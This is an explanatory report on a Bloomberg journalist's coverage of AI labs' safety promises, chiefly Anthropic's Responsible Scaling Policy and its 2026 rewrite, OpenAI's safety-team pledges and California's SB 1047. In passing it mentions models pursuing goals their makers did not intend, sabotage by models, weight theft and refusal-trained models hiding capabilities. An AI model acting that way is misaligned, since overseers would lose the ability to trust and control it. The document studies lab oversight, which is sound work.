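# Shirin Ghaffary's Reporting on the Safety Claims of Anthropic and Rival AI Labs

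## Who Shirin Ghaffary is and how she covers AI labs

Shirin Ghaffary reports on artificial intelligence for Bloomberg News in San Francisco and writes for its newsletter Q&AI. She focuses on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, the companies that train the most capable AI models and that people in the industry call labs. She has profiled Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI with six colleagues in 2020 and promised to build a more responsible lab.

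Promises of that sort are common in the industry. In this report, a safety claim is a lab's public statement that it tests for, limits or will refuse to accept certain dangers from its models. Outsiders can rarely check such a claim, because labs do much of the testing internally and decide what to publish about it. A reporter who gets long interviews with a chief executive and can also talk to employees can sometimes find out what a lab did when keeping its word became expensive. How far to trust that reporting depends on its sources, so it helps to know how Ghaffary works.

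### From social media companies to AI labs

Ghaffary grew up in Silicon Valley, next door to Apple's headquarters according to the trade site Talking Biz News. She studied at the University of California, Berkeley, where she was executive news editor of the student paper. The speaker agency Champions Speakers' profile, *Shirin Ghaffary*, dates her internship at the San Francisco Chronicle to 2013. She also interned at TechCrunch and The Wall Street Journal. She then worked for several years at Elementum, a supply-chain software start-up, rising from business writer to product manager. In 2017 she was back in journalism as a video producer at BuzzFeed News.

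That same year she joined Recode, Vox Media's technology site, and she stayed with Recode and Vox for more than six years. She first covered labour in the technology industry and later the big social platforms. Vox promoted her to senior correspondent in October 2021 and narrowed her beat to social media policy and its intersection with politics (Vox, 2021). She also co-hosted two seasons of *Land of the Giants*, Vox Media's podcast about the largest technology companies, including one on Google. HumanX's conference biography, *Shirin Ghaffary*, highlights her stories on Donald Trump's ban from social media, Mark Zuckerberg's turn to the metaverse and employee activism at big technology companies. The stories on employee activism are the closest to her present work, because staff who object to their employer's actions are also an important source of news about AI safety.

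She moved to Bloomberg in 2023. Matter's *Media on the Move* (2023), a July notice of journalists' job changes, announced that she would start in September as a reporter on AI ethics and policy and launch a weekly newsletter. Bloomberg was building a dedicated AI team that year. By October 2024, Bloomberg's technology editor, Tom Giles, had formally named Seth Fiegerman the team's leader, with Ghaffary, Rachel Metz and Jackie Davalos reporting to him, according to a staff memo that Roush reproduced in *Bloomberg taps reporters to cover TikTok and Meta* (2024).

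Her bylines show the change of subject. Fortune and NDTV both reprint Bloomberg stories and list the ones that carry her name. The top fifteen stories on Fortune's *Shirin Ghaffary* page run from May 2024 to August 2026, and ten concern OpenAI. Social media companies appear mainly in stories about AI business, such as Reddit's alliance with OpenAI and Meta's negotiations to invest in the data-labelling company Scale AI. Most of the fifteen are about money and corporate control, and only one headline, on a California bill, is about preventing harm from AI. NDTV's *Shirin Ghaffary Bloomberg* page has more on safety, including the break-up of an OpenAI safety team in May 2024 and a letter in which OpenAI tried to reassure US senators that August. Both outlets choose what they reprint, so neither list is a fair measure of how much she writes about safety. Still, she writes as a business reporter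 rather than a specialist in AI risk, and covers safety as one part of a lab's story, alongside its funding and its rivals.

### The forms her work takes

Ghaffary's longest pieces are magazine features. The main example is her Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Anthropic, which Bloomberg Law carried on 19 May 2025 under the title *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as 'Ethical' AI Alternative*. A feature has room for scenes, the subject's own account of a decision, and the views of doubters.

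Most of her articles are shorter news reports, which typically describe one development and briefly say how Bloomberg learned of it. When she and Malathi Nayak reported in November 2024 that OpenAI was talking to California's attorney general about changing its corporate structure, they relied on two people familiar with the matter. Other reports rely on company announcements or letters. Anonymous insiders may know what a company would like to hide, but readers cannot judge their motives or how much they saw. Readers know who issued a company statement, but the company has an obvious interest in the result.

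Eight of the fifteen stories on Fortune's page also name up to three other reporters. A shared byline does not show who spoke to which source, so everyone named shares the credit. NDTV's page credits the same four reporters with a story about a possible sale of the gadget maker Humane and, three days later, with one about a European privacy watchdog's view of ChatGPT. The second credit looks like a copying error.

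TEDAI's *Shirin Ghaffary*, another conference biography, describes Q&AI as her weekly newsletter on how AI is changing industries, raising ethical debates and leaving regulators to catch up. A newsletter gives a reporter more room than a news report to explain and to publish a conversation.

Ghaffary also interviews people who don't run labs. In August 2024 she interviewed Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. California's legislature was then considering SB 1047, a bill to set safety standards for companies that make AI models above a certain size and cost. About a week earlier, in *Yoshua Bengio*, a commentary for Fortune, Bengio (2024) had defended the bill as a "light touch and measured first step" and openly disagreed with Fei-Fei Li, a fellow researcher who opposed it. Ghaffary also reported OpenAI's view that the bill would hurt innovation,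 in a story NDTV ran on 22 August. Bengio can judge whether labs need a law to hold them to their promises and, unlike Amodei, has no lab's product to sell, but he lacks Amodei's inside knowledge of what happens at Anthropic.

Ghaffary has talked about her own reporting at least once, on the technology talk show TBPN in June 2025, a few weeks after the Anthropic profile came out. She discussed Anthropic's decision to hold back a model for almost a week while staff tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. TBPN Digest's *Shirin Ghaffary on Anthropic's safety culture, Meta's Scale AI deal* (2025), a summary of the conversation, includes the sceptical view that a lab may cite safety testing when its product isn't ready. According to the summary, she had found no evidence that this was true of Anthropic's delay. She took the possibility seriously enough to look for evidence,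 but finding none doesn't rule it out.

The summary is unreliable for anything more detailed than that. In its next sentence, Amodei tells her that the delay was technical, caused by slowing returns from pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model), and had nothing to do with safety. This contradicts the summary's account of the delay a few lines earlier. The summary probably combines two separate delays, since Ghaffary's profile also mentions that Anthropic, like Google, Meta and OpenAI, had fallen behind schedule on its largest models. Ghaffary doesn't give a view on how dangerous AI is in the TBPN remarks, and her news reports don't reveal one because news reporting leaves out the reporter's opinions.

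### What the labs have promised

The Anthropic story centres on a safety framework, a lab's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile, reported that Amodei hoped the RSP would push competitors to make similar promises and eventually inspire binding regulation. By then, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released similar policies.

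These policies are one kind of voluntary commitment, a safety promise that a lab makes to governments or the public and that no law enforces. Anthropic says the RSP helps satisfy two other sets of voluntary commitments, one made to the White House in 2023 and one made in connection with an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. A lab can rewrite a voluntary commitment at any time. Anthropic lists nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, including version 3.0 in February 2026. To judge whether the company kept its word on a given day, a reader has to start with the version in force that day.

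For early 2025 that text is version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024. It uses a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. When Anthropic announced the scale in 2023, it put systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess, at ASL-1. ASL-2 was for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little to what a malicious person already has. For example, such a model might give instructions for building a biological weapon that are too unreliable to use, or no better than what a search engine turns up.

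Anthropic's 2024 policy sets the ASL-3 threshold at a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Anthropic drew the line there because many more people could then do this kind of damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

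By 2024, an ASL was strictly a set of safeguards, and Anthropic used "capability threshold" for the level of ability that makes those safeguards necessary. People still use "an ASL-3 model" as shorthand for a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards, as Ghaffary does in her profile. The shorthand can mislead because version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, gave the thresholds numbered names, and the numbers do not always match the safeguards. A model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold. For that threshold, Anthropic required ASL-3 security and a written argument that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Ghaffary places the same ability at ASL-4, apparently mistaking the threshold's number for the safety level.

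All of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2 when version 2.0 took effect. Even that level required Anthropic to publish a model card with each model, describing its abilities, limits and safety tests (longer cards are called system cards). Anthropic also had to enforce its usage rules, train its models to avoid harmful answers and guard against opportunistic thieves.

Before leaving a new model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to determine whether it was notably more capable than the last model to go through full testing. If it was, staff had to test it fully too, including versions without safety training, since trained refusals may conceal a model's capabilities. They also had to assume an attacker with realistic resources. On paper, if Anthropic could not show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it had to apply the stricter rules as though the model had crossed it.

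Those rules had two parts, and a model that reached the weapons threshold had to meet both. The deployment standard covered misuse by customers. Anthropic had to build several layers of protection and show, by having its own testers attack the model, that people with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from it consistently. It also had to watch for new ways around the safeguards and close them quickly. The security standard covered theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic had to protect the weights against criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and its own employees. It expected to need roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its staff on security and related work. The standard did not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic.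 Further tests had to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards.

The policy allowed for a lab discovering the problem before its defences were ready. Anthropic could use interim measures, such as blocking certain answers or handing a risky subject to a weaker model, if they gave the same level of assurance. If those were not enough, it had to withdraw the model or, if the shortfall was in security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training any model of comparable or greater ability until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Anthropic said the harshest of these steps "should rarely be necessary".

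To an outsider, the weak point in all this is that two Anthropic employees, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, judged whether a model was below the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. They then had to report any decision to go ahead to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic promised to seek outside experts' views, but gave them no veto. It also promised that staff could report breaches anonymously inside the company, and that no contract would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. For a reporter, that last promise may matter most, because it lets people who saw a decision being made dispute the official account.

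### Three kinds of evidence

An interview can show how a lab's leaders explain a decision, in enough detail for others to compare the explanation later with the written policy and with what the lab went on to do. A news report based on insiders or a company statement can establish that something happened, such as a team closing or a policy changing, but often not why. An assessment by people outside the lab can show how its safety practices compare with a common standard and with those of its rivals, within the limits of the evidence available to the assessors.

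## What the Businessweek profile of Anthropic shows

Ghaffary's profile of Anthropic contains her most detailed account of a lab deciding whether a model was safe to release. Bloomberg Law published it alongside a podcast episode whose title begins "Can Anthropic Win the AI Race Without". The profile refers to its writer only as "a Bloomberg Businessweek reporter" who met Amodei at Anthropic's office that March. The main evidence that Ghaffary wrote it is her TBPN interview, in which, according to TBPN Digest, she recounted what Amodei had told her about a delayed release.

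### The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, Amodei received a Slack message about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic was due to release within days. Senior members of his safety team were worried that, without the right safeguards, the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion.

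Anthropic's frontier red team, which tests its newest models for dangerous abilities, was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. The team set to work in a hotel room with consultants from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, who were also at the conference. Amodei joined by video. The staff offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, which would have kept the release on schedule. Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that he refused: "If you do that, you will not do a good job." After almost a week, the team decided that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

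The RSP required ASL-3 safeguards unless Anthropic could show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the weapons threshold. No Anthropic model had those safeguards until late May, so a bad test result could have kept the model off the market for months or forced Anthropic to weaken it. The people judging the tests therefore had a strong commercial reason to hope for a good result.

Ghaffary's account of the exchange about the 72 hours relies on the word of Amodei, the only participant she quotes. The story flatters him, since his staff offer what most bosses would want to hear and he turns it down. She doesn't report which tests the team ran, how the model scored or whether the Gryphon consultants agreed with the conclusion.

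A later account in TIME, which the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarises, broadly matches hers but puts the conference in Santa Clara, not Santa Cruz, and the delay at 10 days. The longer figure may include time to prepare the release after the tests, but one of the two places must be wrong. TIME also reported that the alarm arose because a controlled trial had suggested the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. The team spent hours on the results, using a bed turned on its side as a desk, and still weren't sure the model was safe.

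The second account, from TIME, is only partly independent because it also relied on access to the company, and the two outlets may have heard the same story from the same few people. Harry Booth, in *Behind my first TIME cover*, describes three days at Anthropic's headquarters and nearly a dozen interviews with executives and researchers.

The outcome is easier to check. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) states that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need ASL-3 protections. In a shorter announcement that month, Anthropic added that it had acknowledged at the time of that decision a "very real possibility" that near-future models would need them. Both documents confirm what Anthropic decided and fit Ghaffary's picture of a company that had begun to worry, but neither is independent evidence that the decision was right.

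Anthropic has since become less confident about what such tests can show. In February 2026, it wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low, though a pass doesn't prove that the risk is high. Longer trials in real laboratories have also been ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. These remarks are about later, stronger models, but they are a reason to treat the verdict on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judgement call by people under pressure, even with the extra days.

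The February 2025 episode is decent evidence that Anthropic's staff could raise an alarm and that Amodei would accept a short delay. TBPN Digest mentions a harder standard, that a safety team with no record of stopping releases is in a precarious position. The episode shows little by that standard, because the tests came out well and Anthropic never had to choose between its policy and a long delay.

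### Selling safety

Ghaffary also shows how Anthropic makes money from its reputation for caution. The company paid for billboards around San Francisco with the lines "AI that you can trust" and "The one without all the drama". She reads them as thinly veiled criticism of OpenAI, whose board had briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

Her main example of a customer is the insurer AIG. Amodei spent most of an hour with AIG's chief executive, Peter Zaffino, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, and Anthropic came away with a multiyear contract to analyse customer data for underwriting. Zaffino said he chose Anthropic for its focus on trustworthiness and citing specific data sources accurately. AIG also had a practical reason to buy, since Anthropic had helped it do the work 8 to 10 times faster in an 18-month pilot.

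Zaffino describes reliability, which is different from the safety that the RSP covers. A model could cite every insurance document correctly and still help someone make a weapon. A word like "trust" on a billboard covers both, which is convenient for Anthropic. The AIG contract shows that a careful image helps win business in a regulated industry, but it is weak evidence that customers will pay for protection against catastrophes.

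*Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models*, a Fortune feature (Goldman, September 2025), presents the company's safety testers as not only attacking its models but also improving its reputation for safety. A story about the red team stopping a release is therefore good publicity as well as evidence.

Amodei calls his case for combining safety with commerce a "race to the top". He argues that if Anthropic shows a lab can build very capable models responsibly and still sell them, competitors will have to match its precautions. He told The Economist that other companies feel compelled to follow Anthropic's example. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led product for Anthropic's AI platform, made the same argument to Fortune (2025) when he spoke of "putting pressure on all the labs". The strategy requires Anthropic to keep winning customers, because rivals have little reason to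 copy a lab that is falling behind. Amodei can therefore defend almost any commercial success as good for safety, which makes the argument hard to test from inside the company.

The profile shows Anthropic under considerable financial pressure. Investors had put in $14 billion. As of April 2025 the company was on track for $2 billion in annual revenue, twice the rate of four months earlier, but it was losing money because training is so expensive. Amodei has said training a single leading model could eventually cost as much as $100 billion. Hemant Taneja, whose firm General Catalyst joined the latest round, told Ghaffary the firm had never written a cheque so big "with this much uncertainty".

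Amodei had resisted some of this pressure early on. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive and an early investor, urged him to set Anthropic up as a conventional start-up, but Amodei insisted on a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. He compromised more on funding. In July 2025 Wired published a leaked Slack message in which he told staff that he had reluctantly decided to seek investment from Gulf states. The Economist quotes him as writing that "No bad person should ever profit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

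Ghaffary does identify one pressure on Anthropic to keep its safety commitments. The company had hired at least half a dozen prominent researchers from OpenAI, and some of them had criticised former employers for drifting from theirs. She presumes they would speak out if Anthropic did the same. That was a reasonable but untested guess in May 2025.

### Two objections to Anthropic's position

Ghaffary writes that some sceptics, whom she doesn't name, ask whether the talk of danger is meant to make AI look more powerful than it is. She raises this just after mentioning the delays to Anthropic's largest models, and a company might most want to look formidable during such delays. Amodei never answers the charge directly in the profile. His closest response is that keeping quiet about what is coming would be "almost an abdication of our moral responsibility".

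Outsiders can't check that statement about his motives, but they can look at how Anthropic uses its warnings, and the evidence is mixed. The company has used fear in its advertising. During the 2026 World Cup it ran a television commercial that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones, according to *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*. Amodei had earlier turned down a proposal for a charm offensive because, as one person present recalled, he thought the stakes were "more existential". His refusal is consistent with believing his own warnings, but also with having noticed that they work.

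Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, returned to the question in 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had a model too powerful to release publicly. He thought the company's history gave reason for cynicism, but pointed out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf does eventually come. This is a good point, because a warning can be both profitable and true. Proof that Anthropic gains from talking about bioweapons would not establish whether its models can help make them.

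The other objection comes from Matthew Yglesias, a writer on economics and policy whom Amodei has consulted about his own writing. Yglesias accepts that Amodei and his team are acting in good faith, but he told Ghaffary that "if you're racing, it's hard to be safe," however good your intentions. This is the more serious problem for Anthropic, because it would remain even if everyone at the company were sincere.

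Amodei concedes much of this. "You can't really fight the market head-on," he told Ghaffary, and he offered the race to the top as his way around the problem. But that depends on rivals following soon enough to matter. If they don't, Anthropic has to choose between slowing down alone and lowering its own standards, a choice that a delay of a week or so was too short to force.

### Anthropic's first ASL-3 model

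Ghaffary wrote that Anthropic fully expected to reach ASL-3 soon, "perhaps imminently". Three days after the profile appeared, the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, at ASL-2.

The new safeguards required money and effort, which counts against the idea that Anthropic's warnings are only advertising. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that read users' requests and the model's answers as they appear and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. They make each answer more expensive to produce and sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which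 gives the company a better chance of noticing.

Anthropic described the move as a precaution because it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. But if the company couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold, the RSP required the move, and "proactively" makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was.

Anthropic had also just made the standard easier to meet. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously made an express exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threshold is about large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that lets anyone bypass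 the safeguards than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights.

The argument is plausible, but the timing is awkward because Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard on the day it needed to, after rewriting part of it the week before. Ghaffary doesn't mention the amendment, which came five days before her profile. Readers who relied on the profile would have known that stricter safeguards were coming, but not that their scope had shrunk.

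### The promise Anthropic withdrew in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) reported that the company was softening "the central commitment of its flagship safety framework". It is unclear whether Ghaffary covered the change. None of the fifteen stories on Fortune's page of her work is about it, but the page lists only a selection.

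The February 2025 delay carried weight because Anthropic had publicly promised since 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate protections weren't ready in time. The commitment applied regardless of what other labs did, but in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations.

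| Version | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.2 | A model has passed a danger threshold, or Anthropic can't show that it is far enough below one | To apply the stricter safeguards, or interim ones that protect as well; otherwise to withdraw the model, and to pause training of comparable or stronger models until security is adequate |
| 3.0 | Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
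| 3.0 | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| 3.0 | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

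Anthropic defines "highly capable" as able to fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons or AI. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, asking whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

The table has no row for the situation Yglesias described, a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic no longer promises to wait in that situation. It still promises that, whatever its competitors do, it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. That promise would cover the original worry about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The change affects more powerful models, for which Anthropic does not yet know how to provide adequate protection.

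The same rewrite removed the entry-level researcher threshold, which Ghaffary had presented as the next big step in danger after weapons. Her profile also quotes an internal memo in which Amodei gave a 70 per cent chance that during 2025 AI would come to do most of the company's key technical tasks, such as writing code and managing experiments. The memo is better evidence of what he expected than an interview would be, because it was written at the time. By 10 February 2026, Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it switched to a much higher threshold, about doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic covered the risk of models working against their makers in a separate section on sabotage, where it promises to report on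 the risk and expects, but does not guarantee, to keep it under control.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is close to Yglesias's objection. It describes a collective action problem, in which the total danger depends on every developer. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says that tests are too ambiguous to persuade governments or other labs to act, that politicians have turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the protections needed for more powerful models may be beyond any one company. It cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would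 have gone against the spirit of the policy.

In the same post, Anthropic says the race to the top has had mixed results. It credits the RSP with prompting the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, which followed within months, and with informing laws in California, New York and the European Union that require labs to publish such documents. The timing is consistent with that claim, but Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence. If rivals had matched its precautions as fully as Amodei hoped, Anthropic would have had much less need to make its promises depend on theirs.

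One argument against the rewrite is that the old promise to stop mattered most in a close race, when a lab has the most to lose by stopping. If every lab makes its caution depend on the others, each can cite a rival as its reason to continue. Anthropic also made the change early, since it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Axios noted that the company had long positioned itself as the industry's conscience, and customers and recruits may have believed in the promise it was now withdrawing.

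The strength of Anthropic's defence depends on whether a pause by one lab would leave the world no safer or would shame other labs or governments into acting. There is no good evidence either way, because no leading lab has tried a long pause. Anthropic can fairly claim that it announced the change openly and before it had broken the old promise. But Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is and how careful its rivals are, and those judgements now determine whether it has to wait.

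Anthropic has replaced the old promise with more disclosure. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it calls public targets and "not hard commitments". If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other labs' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information important to judging the risk. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust power to request such a review in other cases and to approve the choice of reviewers. Outsiders should learn more than under the old policy, but a critical review would not require Anthropic to hold back a model.

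That same month, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Amodei could still tell his staff to take their time, as he says he did in February 2025, but he could also tell them to hurry if a less careful competitor were close behind.

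## What her news reports show about Anthropic and its rivals

Most of the information in the Businessweek profile comes from Anthropic's own leaders. Ghaffary's news reports draw on a wider range of sources, including letters to politicians, resignation posts and anonymous insiders. A single report seldom settles whether a lab kept a promise, but comparing two reports on the same promise, published a few months apart, can reveal more, as her coverage of OpenAI shows.

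### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had at the time to the team's work. The pledge was more precise than most safety claims, and it mattered because researchers need a lot of computing power to study large models.

On 17 May 2024, Ghaffary and Rachel Metz reported that OpenAI had effectively dissolved the safety team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. NDTV credits both reporters, and Daily Maverick reprinted their story as *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024). OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes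 struggled for computing power. An unnamed person familiar with the situation said Leike had already fallen out with the company and that Sutskever's departure was the last straw.

OpenAI and Leike agreed that the team was no longer a separate unit, but they disagreed about what that meant. Leike knew what his team had received, but he had also just lost an argument with his employer. Sutskever had clashed with Altman over the speed of development and helped to remove him briefly in 2023, yet he left saying he was "confident" that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. The story doesn't include how much computing power the team got, so readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had broken its pledge.

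That summer five US senators wrote to OpenAI with questions about safety. According to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require safe AI, the senators were responding to staff claims that OpenAI had rushed safety tests for its newest model. Ghaffary's story about OpenAI's reply, which NDTV (2024) ran on 1 August, relies almost entirely on the company's own statements. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the senators that the company would keep its promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Altman then posted that the commitment was at least 20 per cent for "safety efforts across the entire company".

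In May, Ghaffary and Metz described a pledge to one team working on one long-term problem. By August, the pledge could cover almost anything OpenAI chose to call safety, perhaps including routine work on getting ChatGPT to refuse abusive requests. Altman introduced his version with "as we said last july", as though the terms had not changed. The new wording was much harder to check, though it may have been more generous, since 20 per cent of OpenAI's current computing power could be far more than 20 per cent of what it had in 2023.

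Ghaffary reported both versions without pointing out the difference. She also didn't say whether Kwon answered the allegation about rushed tests. Someone who read only the August story would reasonably think OpenAI had reaffirmed its original promise.

Kwon also promised that OpenAI would not enforce agreements that barred current and former employees from criticising it, except where the company had accepted the same restriction. Anthropic makes a similar promise about staff speech in version 2.0 of its RSP.

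In May 2024, Ghaffary and Metz noted that OpenAI still had a separate Preparedness team for catastrophic risks. OpenAI closed that team too, in August 2026, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. In between, The Next Web lists the closures of the AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and of Mission Alignment, Superalignment's successor, in February 2026. OpenAI reassigned Preparedness's duties to other groups, much as it had said it would spread Superalignment's work across the company. The work may well have continued each time, but a dedicated team is limited evidence of a lab's commitment because the lab can quickly dissolve it.

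### OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047

Three weeks after reassuring the senators, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have made some safety promises enforceable. SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to companies that spent more than $100 million training a large model or more than $10 million fine-tuning one (training an existing model further). It would have required them to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or damage above $500 million. They would also have had to be able to shut their systems down, submit models to third-party testing and send California's attorney general a statement of compliance. The bill would have let the attorney general sue companies that failed to comply and given legal protection to employees who raised safety concerns.

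Ghaffary explained the dispute in *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024), a story published by NDTV. The story is useful to examine because it draws on several kinds of source and because her main document, OpenAI's letter, is now public.

| Claim in the story | Kind of source | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opposes the bill because it would slow innovation and because regulation should be federal | Document: OpenAI's letter to Wiener, which Bloomberg obtained | OpenAI took this position. The effect on innovation is a forecast by a company the bill would regulate |
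| OpenAI has put talks about expanding its San Francisco offices on hold because of uncertainty over regulation | Unnamed source: one person familiar with its property plans | This may be true, but nobody else in the story confirms it, and it supports OpenAI's case |
| The letter "doesn't criticize a single provision in the bill" | Named source: Wiener | Readers can check this against the letter |
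| The bill asks large labs to do what they have already committed to doing | Named source: Wiener | This is fair for safety testing, but the threat of a lawsuit would be new |
| Anthropic would support the bill with some of Wiener's amendments | Company statement, made earlier | Anthropic has made a conditional promise, and its next move will show whether it meant it |
| OpenAI and other technology firms have hired lobbyists who are working on the bill | Document: state filings | The lobbying is real, but the story doesn't show what the lobbyists asked for |

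Ghaffary's quotations match the letter, which also shows that Wiener exaggerated slightly. OpenAI (2024) singled out the safety plans that developers would have to write, and the powers of the attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models. It objected to a state being in charge of them. It didn't argue that the plans were too demanding, and it said it supported the bill's focus on developing AI safely.

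Ghaffary left out that expression of support. She also reported that Wiener had dropped a proposed "Frontier Model Division" but didn't mention the Board, so a reader could easily have thought the bill no longer created any new state body.

OpenAI's letter is consistent with two readings of the company's attitude to its own promises. One is that OpenAI liked safety commitments only while nobody could enforce them. It cited its voluntary commitments to the White House as part of the federal effort already under way. It also listed three bills in Congress that it supported, but as OpenAI described them, they would back a government AI safety institute, widen access to research resources and teach people about AI. None sounds like it would create a duty that a lab could be sued for neglecting. The kinder reading is that OpenAI really did want one national law, and plenty of people without a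 financial stake also worry about fifty different sets of rules.

Anthropic's behaviour is more informative because it accepted the prospect of enforcement. A week later, Ghaffary (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* that the state Assembly had passed the bill by 41 votes to 9. By then, Anthropic had said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs" and that it could feasibly comply. Its support was cautious, and Wiener had already softened the bill by adopting several of Anthropic's suggested amendments and removing criminal liability for companies that broke the rules. Even so, Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was prepared to let the attorney general sue it.

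Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as OpenAI wanted, but he didn't adopt its main argument. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He did share the worry about innovation, but his message is poor evidence that OpenAI's letter led to the veto.

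Senator Scott Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which became law. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by his office, describes a bill that requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and that protects whistleblowers. The emphasis had moved from preventing harm to disclosing what a company does about it, which helps reporters but requires less of labs.

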